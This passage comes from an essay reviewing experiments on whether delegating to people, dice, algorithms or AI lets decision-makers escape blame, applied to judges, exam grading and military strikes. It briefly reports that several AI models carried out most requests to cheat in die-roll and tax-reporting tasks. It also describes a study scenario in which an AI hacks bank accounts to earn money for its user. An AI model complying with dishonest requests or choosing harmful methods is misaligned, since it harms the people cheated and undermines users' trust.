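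The rules of the game may also exaggerate how much better delegating to a person protects the first player than relying on a die does. Receivers who punished an unfair first player used nearly all of their seven points, so if they also wanted to punish an unfair delegate, they had to take less from the first player. Part of the 69 per cent may come from this limit rather than from a milder view of what the first player did. Receivers spent no points on the die, so the limit cannot explain why they took less from first players who relied on it.

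Another possible explanation is that a 40 per cent risk of an unfair split is a smaller offence than choosing one for certain. If receivers had punished strictly in proportion to the risk, they would have taken 0.4 × 4.64, or about 1.9 points, from a first player who used the die. They took 2.98, so on this reckoning the die gave her no extra protection. With a human delegate, the same calculation gives 1.7 points, and receivers took only 1.31. But receivers were clearly not judging by risk alone, because when the die picked the fair split they took only 0.56 points from a first player who had done the same thing.

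In these early experiments, the die is the closest thing to an AI system. It has no intentions, gains nothing from its choice and cannot be punished, and the players knew its odds in advance, much as a buyer might know a system's stated error rate. But a die has no information, so leaving a grave decision to it looks careless. An AI might protect a leader better, because she can say that she wanted the best available forecast and used a system trained on years of intelligence.

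In other ways, an AI might protect a leader less. She can overrule an AI adviser, whereas the first player could not overrule the die after it had picked the unfair split. Some of the blame may also go to the AI's developer instead of disappearing, as it did with the die. The 36 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how much blame an AI would take from a leader, but it does suggest that people may blame a decision-maker less even when there is no other person to blame.

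### Who raised the risk?

Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a way to calculate each player's responsibility for an unfair split. An observer starts with a belief about how likely the unfair split is before anyone moves, and each player's move may raise or lower that probability. If the unfair split results, a player's responsibility is her share of all the increases that players caused. Increases caused by chance do not count, and if the result is fair, nobody is responsible.

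Let α be the share of first players who choose the unfair split themselves, δ the share who delegate, and β the share of delegates who are unfair. The probability of an unfair split is α + δβ at the start and β once the first player has delegated. If delegating raised the probability, her share of the responsibility is

(β − α − δβ) / (1 − α − δβ).

In the main version of the game, 6 of the 36 first players chose unfairly and 20 delegated, and 8 of the 20 delegates chose unfairly. The starting probability of an unfair outcome was therefore 14 in 36, or 38.9 per cent. Delegating raised it by 1.1 percentage points, to 40 per cent, and the delegate's unfair choice raised it by another 60 points, to 100 per cent. The first player's share of the total increase is 1.1 / 61.1, or a little under 2 per cent. Rounding the frequencies to 17, 56 and 40 per cent first gives about 1 per cent.

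When the first player delegated the choice and the second player chose unfairly, about a quarter of the points that receivers took from the two players came from the first.

In their own analysis, Bartling and Fischbacher used people's beliefs about the game, not these frequencies. They paid 32 other students to guess how the players had behaved. On average, the students guessed that 49 per cent of first players had delegated, that 38 per cent of those who had not delegated had been unfair, and that 34 per cent of delegates had been unfair. With these averages, delegating lowers the probability of an unfair split from 36 to 34 per cent, so the first player bears no responsibility. The researchers instead calculated her share of responsibility separately from each student's guesses and took the mean, which was 2 per cent.

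Even so, the responsibility measure predicted punishment better than the alternatives. By itself it accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in the points that receivers took from the first two players. A measure based only on whether the result was unequal accounted for 21 per cent, one based on how unkind each player's intentions were accounted for 29 per cent, and the two combined accounted for 37 per cent. The responsibility measure does well because it identifies the person who made the final choice, whom receivers punished most.

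The measure does less well on the delegator because it compares her with the average player. If many people in her position would have been unfair, she adds little risk by delegating, so the measure assigns her little responsibility. Receivers seem to have compared her choice with the fair split she could have chosen. The same disagreement could arise over a leader who lets an AI decide whether to strike. She may say that the system was no more likely to order an attack than her colleagues would have been, and her critics may reply that she could have waited.

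### Delegates who could not have done better

The delegate in Zurich was free to choose the fair split, so receivers had some reason to blame him. Other researchers tested whether a decision-maker can also avoid blame by delegating to someone without that freedom. *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) describes an experiment with 64 people in which a first player could divide $10 with a recipient or sell the right to divide it to an intermediary, who could not refuse to buy. A fourth person, who had lost nothing, could then reduce the first player's earnings at no cost to himself.

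When the first player sold the right for $10, the intermediary had nothing left to share. The first player alone had caused this outcome, which was the same as if she had kept the whole $10. Yet the average punishment was $4.30 when she sold and $5.22 when she kept the money. Punishers could not have shifted deductions to the intermediary, because the rules let them punish only the first player. Coffman concluded that even a completely passive intermediary puts some distance between a wrongdoer and the result.

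The effect did not appear in every version. When an intermediary took money from the recipient, using an intermediary did not reliably change the punishment, perhaps because taking money seems worse than keeping it. People who had sold the right when they played the first role were also more lenient towards others who sold it. Few voters have had to decide whether to go to war, so they may have less sympathy for a leader who delegates.

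Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman adapted the Zurich game in California, with 236 participants in 2010 and 2011. A first player could split $20 equally among herself, a second player and two receivers, or she could take $9 for herself and give $9 to the second player, leaving $2 for one receiver and nothing for the other. If she delegated, the second player could decide only which receiver got the $2. In another version, he only clicked a button that made a computer pick the receiver at random. Anyone who delegated in either version knew the result would be unfair.

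| Experiment | Who or what received the choice | Taken from first player if she chose | Taken if she delegated | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher | A player free to be fair | 4.27 points | 1.31 points | 69% |
| Bartling and Fischbacher | A die, unfair 40% of the time | 4.64 points | 2.98 points | 36% |
| Oexl and Grossman | A player with two unfair options | $2.58 | $1.92 | 26% |
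| Oexl and Grossman | A player who starts a random draw | $2.17 | $1.64 | 24% |
| Coffman | A buyer with nothing left to share | $5.22 | $4.30 | 18% |

The rules of these experiments differed too much for close comparison, and the result for the random draw is weak because only 32 receivers took part. But delegating protected the first player much more when the delegate could have been fair than in any other case. People seem to excuse a delegator mainly when they can blame another person who was free to act differently, and to a lesser extent when the delegator is merely removed from the outcome. If so, how well an AI protects a leader from blame may depend on whether the public sees it as a decision-maker or as a complicated random device. Later experiments with algorithms test this more directly.

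Receivers in California also punished the powerless second player. They took $1.72 from him when he had chosen between the two unfair splits, up from $0.95 when the first player had chosen. When he only clicked the button, his punishment hardly changed. Bartling and Fischbacher's measure can't explain the increase, because the unfair result was already certain before he chose. People may similarly blame an operator for picking a target from a machine's list, even if every option on it was bad.

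Oexl and Grossman found less evidence that people delegate to escape punishment. About as many first players chose an unfair split themselves as delegated the choice, although delegating was more profitable. Those who expected delegation to reduce their punishment the most were not significantly more likely to delegate. Oexl and Grossman suggest that some first players may have felt it was wrong to have someone else do the harm.

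### Delegation without punishment, and blame without money

Six of the first players in Zurich delegated even though nobody could punish them. They may have wanted the larger share without seeing themselves as greedy. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber studied this kind of motive in three experiments in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010). Principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing.

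Bartling and Fischbacher attribute this result to the principal feeling less responsible and the agent feeling that he is only carrying out orders. The principals also chose whom to hire, which gave agents a reason to be stingy. A government buying a warning system could similarly pick the supplier whose system raises the alarm as readily as ministers would like. Delegation may then lead to harsher decisions even if no one involved expects an inquiry. This study measured what recipients received, not whom they held responsible, so it provides little evidence about whether the public would blame the government less.

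The other experiments measured blame through money. Hill (*Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, 2015) objected that the researchers never established that participants thought an unequal split was wrong. A receiver who takes points from a richer player may just want to even out the earnings. An earlier study by Sanjiv Erat had used lying as the offence, but Hill pointed out that people also disagree about whether a lie is wrong.

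Hill therefore asked people directly. Participants read short accounts in which a legislature either brought about a harmful result itself or delegated to an administrative agency, and then rated how blameworthy each was. They blamed the legislature significantly less when it had delegated, even when the agency was effectively powerless to change the result. This experiment is the closest of these to Fiorina's theory because it concerns the same institutions and measures blame itself. However, participants gave up nothing by being lenient or harsh, and rating blame on a questionnaire is quite different from voting.

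### From students to heads of government

The receivers in these games probably resemble voters more than the first players resemble leaders. Voters are ordinary people who often judge a decision after seeing its outcome, and the experiments show that ordinary people sometimes punish a decision-maker less because someone else made the final choice. Heads of government have spent years competing for office and have advisers whose job is to think about blame. They may be much quicker than a student to see the advantage of delegating, or more confident that they can talk their way out of blame.

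The size of the effects probably won't carry over to real security decisions. A first player in Zurich could lose at most 7 points, or about $17, and never met the people who punished her. A leader can lose her office and reputation, so she has a stronger motive to avoid blame, but her opponents also have a stronger motive to expose her attempt. The receivers knew exactly who had decided what, while the public may have to rely on the leader's own account of a secret military decision.

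The offence is also different. An unfair first player knowingly enriched herself at the expense of two others, whereas a leader who orders a strike on a false warning has usually made a factual mistake and may gain nothing from it. People might forgive such a mistake more easily than greed, and the leader would then have less need of a scapegoat. Or they might think somebody should be held responsible for hundreds of deaths, whatever the leader intended.

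Voters also have fewer ways to punish than the receivers had. A receiver could take five points from the delegate and two from the first player. Voters cannot vote against an intelligence chief or a piece of software, so those angry about a failed strike can only keep the leader or remove her, even if they think she deserves just a quarter of the blame.

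## Officials who follow algorithms: is blame deflected? 2016 to 2026

By 2016, judges in many American states saw a computer-generated risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant or how long to imprison one. That year the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence of Eric Loomis, whose judge had cited a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. The court let judges consider such scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. These judges are a better comparison for a leader with an AI adviser than the Zurich students who left a choice to a die, because the judges receive advice, make the decision themselves and, in many states, later face voters.

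The legal scholar Harry Surden predicted that judges would be inclined to follow algorithmic risk scores to protect themselves from blame. If a judge releases a defendant with a high score and he commits a crime, critics can fault her for overriding a seemingly precise number, but if she follows a score that turns out to be wrong, she can cite it in her defense. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) quotes Surden as writing that the safer route "is to simply adopt the automated recommendation". He worried that accountability would shift from the judge to the system, and from the public sector to the companies that sell it.

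Surden claimed that judges expect to be blamed less if they follow the score, and that the public does blame them less.

### Bail in Kentucky

The best evidence about what judges do comes from a change in Kentucky law. From March 2011 to June 2013, the state used a single checklist to score how likely a defendant was to miss court or be arrested again. Officials telephoned the judge and could report whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The scoring stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving the official a reason as short as "flight risk".

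Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. If a recommendation only gives judges information about a defendant's risk, this one should have changed nothing, because judges could already learn the risk level. If it also makes mistakes less damaging to judges, they should have become more lenient.

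In Albright's model, the judge compares two expected costs to her reputation. Let m be the chance that a defendant released without money bail misbehaves, and M what this would cost her. Let d be the chance that money bail keeps him in jail, and D what that would cost her. She requires money bail when

d × D < m × M.

D is usually small, because a person in jail can't show that he would have behaved well outside it. Suppose d = 0.5, D = 3, m = 0.2 and M = 10. The expected loss is then 1.5 from money bail and 2 from leniency, so the judge requires the money. If a recommendation to be lenient lets her share the blame and reduces M to 6, the expected loss from leniency falls to 1.2, and she releases the defendant even though her opinion of him has not changed.

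Albright examined about 131,000 cases. Around 90 per cent of defendants had low or moderate scores, but before the law changed, judges had let only 32 per cent of all defendants avoid money bail. Afterwards, lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about half. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so some of this rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the scores. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, even though judges hardly needed the scores to identify them as low-risk.

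This is good evidence that recommendations change decisions, but Albright only infers that blame is the reason. She observed judges' decisions without observing their fears, and describes her results as "consistent with" lower liability. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect the legislature's policy, or because it was slightly easier than giving a reason. Albright supports the blame explanation with some anecdotes, such as that judges in New York routinely told courts the law had forced them to release people.

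Any protection from blame in Kentucky also came more from politicians than from the algorithm. The checklist ranked defendants, but the legislature chose to recommend leniency for everyone who scored below 14 out of 24. It could have set the cut-off at 2 and recommended far more money bail with the same checklist. A judge who followed the recommendation could therefore say that elected lawmakers had told her to. A head of government who follows an AI's warning of attack has no such authority above her, unless her parliament has approved the threshold.

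A 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools' recommendations. This does not contradict Albright, since some of the defendants who no longer had to pay bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home.

Elections provide a more direct test of the blame motive. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and rates of misconduct by defendants barely changed. The judges relied more on the algorithm when voters could punish them, without making noticeably better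 decisions, which is roughly what one would expect if they wanted protection from blame. But the advice was to detain, and a judge seeking re-election may want to look tough on crime whatever an algorithm recommends. The evidence for blame avoidance would be stronger if judges also followed unpopular advice to release people just before an election.

### The "mutant algorithm"

In 2020 the British prime minister publicly blamed an algorithm for a policy failure. The government had cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, and teachers estimated their pupils' grades instead. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, then used an algorithm to bring the estimates into line with earlier years' results. The New European reported that it lowered almost 40 per cent of A-level results. Pupils who had lost university places protested outside the education ministry, and within days the government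 abandoned the algorithm and accepted the teachers' grades.

On 26 August 2020, Boris Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that "a mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades, according to ITV News' *Boris Johnson sacks education mandarin and blames exam fiasco on 'mutant algorithm'* (2020). The algorithm had largely done what ministers wanted, although the word "mutant" suggested that it had malfunctioned. That spring, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had instructed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to that of previous years, which meant lowering many of the teachers' generous estimates.

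Only officials lost their posts at the time. Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, had resigned the day before Johnson's remark. On the day he made it, the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant in the education ministry, would leave on 1 September, months before his term was due to end. Times Higher Education quoted an official statement that the prime minister saw "a need for fresh official leadership". Williamson stayed for another year before Johnson dismissed him in a reshuffle. He received a knighthood in 2022.

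Critics did not accept the excuse. The head of a teachers' union called Johnson's words "brazen", as PublicTechnology's *Johnson blames 'mutant algorithm' for exams debacle* (2020) reported, and accused him of shrugging off a disaster that his own government had created. An opposition politician said that two scapegoats could not save Williamson. The Institute for Government's *Gavin Williamson should go too* allowed that the officials might have been right to go if their advice had been bad, but argued that responsibility did not stop with them. (Slater sat on the institute's board.)

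It is unclear how much the algorithm itself helped Johnson or Williamson. If the public had accepted that a machine was at fault, nobody would have had as much need to leave. The algorithm may have helped indirectly, because it belonged to a regulator whose head could resign. If a prime minister blames a commercial AI system for a mistaken strike, the officials who bought it, tested it or passed on its warning will have good reason to worry about their own jobs.

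### The judge and the drunk driver

Ozer and colleagues tested Surden's claim about the public with a story in which a judge gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In one version the judge decided alone. In the others, an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both advised the judge, who either followed a recommendation of probation or overrode a recommendation of imprisonment. Respondents rated how much they blamed each party from 1 to 10.

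The researchers ran this study on two samples that matched the American population. The first, in June 2021, included 923 people who passed the attention checks, and the second had 1,842. Respondents blamed the judge about 9 per cent more for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, and about 6 per cent more for overriding it. Surden had predicted, and the researchers expected, that following the algorithm would reduce blame and overriding it would increase blame.

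These differences are small. Nine per cent of the scale is about 0.8 of a point, and the difference had no detectable effect on whether respondents would vote for the judge. Whether the advice came from the algorithm, the probation officer or both also made no significant difference. But a judge who already has a score on file must either follow it or override it, so she needs to know which is safer. Ozer and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, though the results slightly favoured overriding.

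Respondents blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. Unlike the Zurich receivers, who had a limited number of points, they could blame the algorithm as much as they liked and still hold the judge fully responsible. A leader may therefore persuade the public that an AI failed and still be blamed just as much.

In March 2022 the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,423 new respondents and only three versions of the story: the judge decided alone, followed the algorithm or overrode it. The differences were in the same direction as before but were smaller and no longer statistically significant. Following an algorithm does not seem to noticeably protect a judge from blame, since none of the three samples showed the reduction that Surden's argument requires. The evidence is too weak to conclude that it makes people blame the judge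 more.

The second study also measured respondents' trust in experts. When the judge overrode the algorithm, those who trusted experts most placed about 33 per cent more blame on the judge than those who trusted experts least. Only the most trusting, a minority, blamed the judge more for overriding the algorithm than for deciding alone. So Surden may be right about part of the public. A politician whose supporters mostly trust experts would have more reason to fear overriding an AI than one whose supporters distrust experts.

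Ozer and colleagues also looked for a reason why following an algorithm's advice might attract blame. Respondents who read that the judge had agreed with the algorithm were more likely to think the judge should have relied more on personal judgement, and those who thought so blamed the judge more. They seem to have seen following the algorithm as an abdication of duty. One said of judges that "they hold the office". The researchers estimated that this view explained about 66 per cent of the effect of agreeing with the algorithm. But the total effect in that sample was under 3 per cent of the scale, and the researchers warn that a correlation can be mistaken for a cause in this kind of analysis.

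The experiment covered only one kind of mistake, in which the judge was too lenient and someone died. If a judge jails a harmless person on an algorithm's advice, nobody learns that he was harmless, so the researchers could not test that mistake. A leader who attacks because of a false warning makes this second kind of mistake, and people may judge her differently. They may be more forgiving because she acted to prevent a disaster, or less forgiving because she killed people who posed no threat.

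### Sharing the work with an AI

Ozer and colleagues described the algorithm as a tool that gave advice. More recent AI systems can behave more like colleagues, so blaming them might seem more plausible. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 1,801 people in total (*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, 2026). Participants read about a bank team, made up of either two people or one person and an AI system, that had made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some customers. The story did not indicate which member was at fault, and participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two.

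In the last experiment, participants assigned an employee called Jo 55 out of 100 points of responsibility when Jo's partner was human and 64 when it was an AI. Participants who imagined themselves in Jo's place accepted 45 points with a human colleague and 56 with an AI. Across the experiments, the human's share was 7 to about 14 points higher with an AI partner. This held for minor filing errors as well as serious harm.

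Participants thought the AI had less freedom to choose than a human partner, which partly explained why they held the human more responsible. Their views on whether the AI could make plans or understand feelings made no measurable difference. This fits the California experiment by Oexl and Grossman, in which delegating gave less protection when the delegate had no fair option.

An AI therefore seems to be a worse scapegoat than a colleague. It might still be better than having none, because Jo's AI partner took 36 points of responsibility that would otherwise have fallen on Jo. But the slider forced participants to take responsibility from one partner to give it to the other. Ozer and colleagues let people rate each party separately, and the judge received no less blame. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not test a version in which Jo worked alone, and their slider left out the bank's managers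 and the AI's developer. They did not preregister their predictions, which makes the exact size of the effect less certain.

People will blame an AI more than its user if the AI appears to have chosen the harmful act itself. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) includes a story in which a user asks an AI to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, the AI's blame fell to 47 and the user's rose to 87. When the AI had chosen the goal of getting money as well as the method, the ratings differed little from when it had chosen only the method.

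This result need not contradict the bank experiments. The bank's customers suffered from a mistake whose origin was unclear, whereas here participants knew exactly what the user had asked for. The user who only wanted money had also done nothing obviously wrong. A leader who asks an AI system to keep the country safe, and finds that it has launched a cyberattack, may be able to make a similar defence, but it would be a poor defence for ordering an airstrike that the AI had only recommended.

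When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, participants saw the developer as an important cause and the user as less of a cause, but they did not reduce the AI's part. A leader might therefore deflect more blame by accusing the company than by accusing its product, although the company is also more likely to dispute the accusation.

### Blame that has to go somewhere

Blame placed on an AI system has no legal effect unless someone else takes it on. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, including a voice-cloning scam and the deletion of a company's files. Each participant judged two of four cases. They first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked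 them to divide the fault again.

Most participants had not blamed the AI at all, but 36 per cent had done so in at least one case. They did not all transfer the AI's share to the company that deployed it, although one might expect the company to answer for the AI much as an employer answers for an employee. Two participants first gave 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One then moved the AI's share to the company, raising it to 55 per cent, and left the other shares unchanged. The other gave 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user, so the company's share fell and the victim's more than doubled.

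Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". By their stricter measure, jurors shifted some of the AI's fault to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73 per cent). Some of these jurors had only scaled up the other three shares proportionally to total 100 again. If this does not count as leakage, the figure falls to 27 per cent. Every participant received the same instruction between the two rounds, so the experiment cannot rule out that some of them simply changed their minds.

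A leader who acts on the advice of a purchased AI system is roughly in the user's position. By the stricter measure, users were assigned more fault in about half of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, so she cannot count on the developer to take all the blame. Victims were assigned more fault in about four in ten. After a mistaken strike on a neighbouring state, some of her supporters may likewise blame that state for holding exercises so close to the border.

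### Do people choose machines to escape blame?

All of these experiments measure how observers react, and provide little evidence about why someone decides to use an AI. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl studied observers and delegators together. In 2019 they gave 149 people at a German university ten logic puzzles. Each person then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's payment. For some the delegate was another person, and for others it was an algorithm that made errors as often as the people in the room. The participant whose payment was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's earnings by up to 4 euros, depending on who had solved the puzzle and whether the answer was right.

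When the answer was wrong, people in the algorithm group who had relied on their own work received an average of 0.85 euros, while those who had delegated to the algorithm received 1.30 euros, a statistically significant difference. Delegating to a person brought almost no advantage, with delegators receiving 0.83 euros and those who had relied on their own work receiving 0.73. When the answer was right, delegating to either one did not reduce the reward. The algorithm thus gave some protection after a failure without reducing credit for success, a better trade-off than the one in Fiorina's calculation.

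The effect was only about 45 cents and comes from one small experiment. The difference was significant in one group and not in the other, but that does not establish that algorithms protect people better than human delegates do. In Zurich, human delegates protected people more than a die did, perhaps because those delegates had chosen to be unfair, whereas a delegate who gets a puzzle wrong has made an honest mistake.

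The contrast with the judge in the drunk-driving story may matter more. Feier and colleagues' participants handed over the task completely, as did the first players who used a die, and people treated both groups more leniently. The judge, who only took advice and kept the power to decide, was not treated more leniently. The experiments differ in too many ways to be sure, but they suggest that a leader who follows an AI adviser may get less protection from blame than one who hands the decision over completely.

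Participants made little attempt to use the protection the algorithm offered. Fifty-six per cent delegated to an algorithm when they had that option and 46 per cent delegated to a person when they had that one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The best predictor of delegating was how many puzzles people thought they had got wrong. They apparently delegated because they wanted the other participant to get paid, which is much the same reason governments give for buying AI systems.

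Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found a motive closer to blame avoidance. Participants earned more money if they reported higher die rolls than they had seen. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Others had to let a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how they instructed it:

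| How participants instructed the machine | Share who asked for honest reports |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train it | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. Someone who writes a rule to report every die roll of 1 as a 6 has plainly ordered a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit has asked for much the same thing but can tell herself that the machine worked out the details. In a security ministry, the equivalent of the dial might be an instruction to a warning system to "minimise the risk of surprise attack", which sounds prudent and spares the minister from stating how many false alarms or mistaken strikes she would accept.

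However, nobody could punish the participants for cheating, so they were probably protecting their opinion of themselves more than avoiding blame from others. In a second study, participants could choose between delegating and reporting the rolls themselves. The researchers expected more of them to delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated whichever method of instruction they were offered. Being able to be vague changed what people asked the machine to do, but apparently did not make them more likely to use it.

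When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they requested about as much cheating from a human agent as from an AI model in the die-roll task, and only slightly more from the AI in a task about declaring income for tax. But the human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. Four AI models released in 2023 and 2024 carried out about 60 per cent of these requests in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task. An intelligence chief may similarly refuse to remove the caveats from a report that a minister wants to use as cover. Software might remove them, although newer models may refuse more often.

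### Cover that the public does not grant

Officials may follow an algorithm for protection even if people do not blame them less for doing so, because they act on the blame they expect and have few chances to find out whether that expectation is right. An official who overrides a warning and is wrong can become a news story. When a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal over the low bail set for a man who later killed, critics pointed out that the bail had not matched the risk assessment. Officials remember such cases, but they are less likely to hear about someone who overrode a score and was right, because nothing happened.

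Ozer and colleagues surveyed the public, but officials may also be thinking of a different audience. A judge may worry more about a disciplinary panel, and a therapist about a lawsuit. Albright cites a school therapist who found it hard to imagine ignoring an AI system that had marked a student as high-risk. A lawyer or an investigating committee is likely to ask whether an official followed the usual procedure, and "I followed the system's recommendation" is a better answer to them than to a grieving family. A head of government has to satisfy both audiences, so following the recommendation may help her with a commission of inquiry, but she may still lose the election.

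If an official is undecided and the AI recommends one option, even a slight chance of an excuse may be enough to make her follow it, because she gives up almost nothing by doing so. She loses more if she expects so much protection that she accepts worse advice. The leader in the earlier example chose the less accurate AI because she expected 6 units of blame for each of its mistakes and 10 for each of her analysts'. If the public blames her equally in both cases, the AI, which is wrong in a quarter of its warnings, brings her an average of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 units of blame per warning, compared with 2 for the analysts. She then gets more mistakes and more blame, and she may not learn that the AI doesn't protect her until after the first false alarm.

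## Whom the public blames for military AI, 2016 to 2026

A drone's operator may fly it and pick its target, approve a target that software has picked, or do little more than watch. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans that varied how autonomous the machine was. When a mistake killed civilians, respondents blamed the operator less if the machine was more autonomous. By contrast, following an algorithm did not protect a judge from blame in the experiments that Kennedy and Ozer had also worked on.

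A simple explanation is that respondents blamed the operator of an autonomous drone less because the operator contributes less to its mistakes. They were probably not excusing the operator for trusting a machine they considered better than a person, since they thought the weapon was about as reliable under full machine control as under full human control.

This finding offers leaders only limited reassurance, because operators rarely decide whether to buy an autonomous weapon or whether to attack. Zwald and colleagues measured blame on the operator, so their results don't show how blame on the commander or the president changes. The blame that operators escaped may have shifted to the machine or its maker, or it may have disappeared. If it moved up the chain of command, autonomy would protect operators but increase the blame on leaders.

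However, *Public Perception, Approval of and Blame Attribution in Using Military Drones*, a University of Houston thesis, found that the public tends to blame the humans involved for unintended damage at every level of automation. Both findings can be true, because respondents may blame operators less when the drone is more autonomous but still blame them more than the drone.

### Robots, operators and officers

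People blame a machine more when it is called autonomous. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) gave 145 people short accounts of accidents, such as one in which a metal rod on a production line impaled a worker's shoulder. The accounts were identical except that some called the equipment an "autonomous robot" and others a "machine". On a scale from 1 to 7, people blamed the robots about 0.3 points more, and a second experiment with 143 people produced a similar result. Participants thought the robots were more able to plan and control themselves, which partly explained the extra blame. But in the first experiment, the wording did not change how much they blamed the manager in charge of safety.

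In a third experiment, 282 people read about an armed humanoid robot. The researchers varied its sensors, its ability to track targets and the amount of human oversight to make it seem more or less able to act by itself. In the story, a commanding officer ordered a technical operator to send the robot on a raid to capture or kill a terrorist. The robot fired its machine gun in circumstances "not fully clear", and a civilian girl later died of her wounds.

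Participants blamed the more sophisticated robot more than the simpler one, at 3.53 points compared with 2.95. Blame for the operator was 4.73 with the sophisticated robot and 4.90 with the simpler one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Blame for the officer hardly changed, at 5.02 and 5.03. Participants therefore blamed the more sophisticated robot more without noticeably reducing their blame for the people who used it.

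This does not really contradict Zwald and colleagues. The small difference for the operator was in the direction they found, but the experiment had too few participants to detect it reliably. The difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a third. Detecting the smaller difference as reliably would take roughly 1,600 people for each version of the story. The result for the officer is more discouraging for a leader who wants to avoid blame, because there is no sign that a cleverer robot helped the person who gave the order.

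People who blamed the robot more tended to blame the officer slightly less, but the correlation was only −0.16, so one rating accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in the other.

Accidents involving self-driving cars may be a better guide to how the public blames those higher up. Dawtry and Callan cite a 2016 study by Jamy Li and colleagues in which a car's autonomy increased blame mostly for its manufacturer and the government. The public might similarly blame a government for letting a machine kill people. However, nobody orders a car to attack, and voters may be more likely to blame a road accident on a failure of regulation than they would a mistaken strike.

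### A general who sends a machine

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that neither its programmer nor its commander could justly be held responsible, and that it makes no sense to punish a machine, leaving a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023) turned his example into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany.

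In their story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system that could make its own decisions. They then rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths.

Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, though they still rated its responsibility above the midpoint of the scale on average. They held the general more responsible if he had sent the AI. The difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation and was similar in all three countries. In the United States and Germany, the general's average rating was clearly above the midpoint only when he had sent the AI. Japanese participants held him responsible in both versions.

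The average responsibility assigned to the general and pilot together was about the same whether the pilot was human or an AI. People seem to have assigned to the general roughly the responsibility they did not assign to the AI pilot. In Zurich, by contrast, some of the blame disappeared when a first player let a die choose. Perhaps people demand a culprit for a massacre more than for an unfair division of points, or perhaps they see an AI that makes its own decisions as more blameworthy than a die.

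General Smith delegated the mission in both versions, so the experiment shows that sending an AI protected him from blame less than sending a human subordinate did. It did not test whether he would have been blamed less for bombing the soldiers himself, but participants held him less responsible for sending the AI than they held the human pilot for dropping the bomb. That comparison is rough, because a general and a pilot have different duties and Smith had not ordered a war crime. Participants held the person who did the harm himself most responsible, followed by the one who sent a machine and then the one who sent a human. The Zurich experiments produced the same order.

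Smith also broke no obvious rule by sending the aircraft. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied cases in which a human and a machine act independently and either may break a norm. Their three studies, with 628 people in total, used stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. People blamed whichever one broke the norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more people blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

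This suggests that blaming an AI can work better, but only when the AI has visibly done something wrong by itself. A leader who follows a false warning is in a different position, because the AI only made a forecast and the leader gave the order.

### Advice and execution

Perhaps blame decreased for the drone operator but not for the judge because the drone acted, whereas the algorithm only gave advice. If so, leaders who want to avoid blame should prefer machines that carry out decisions to machines that recommend them. Comparing the experiments can test this.

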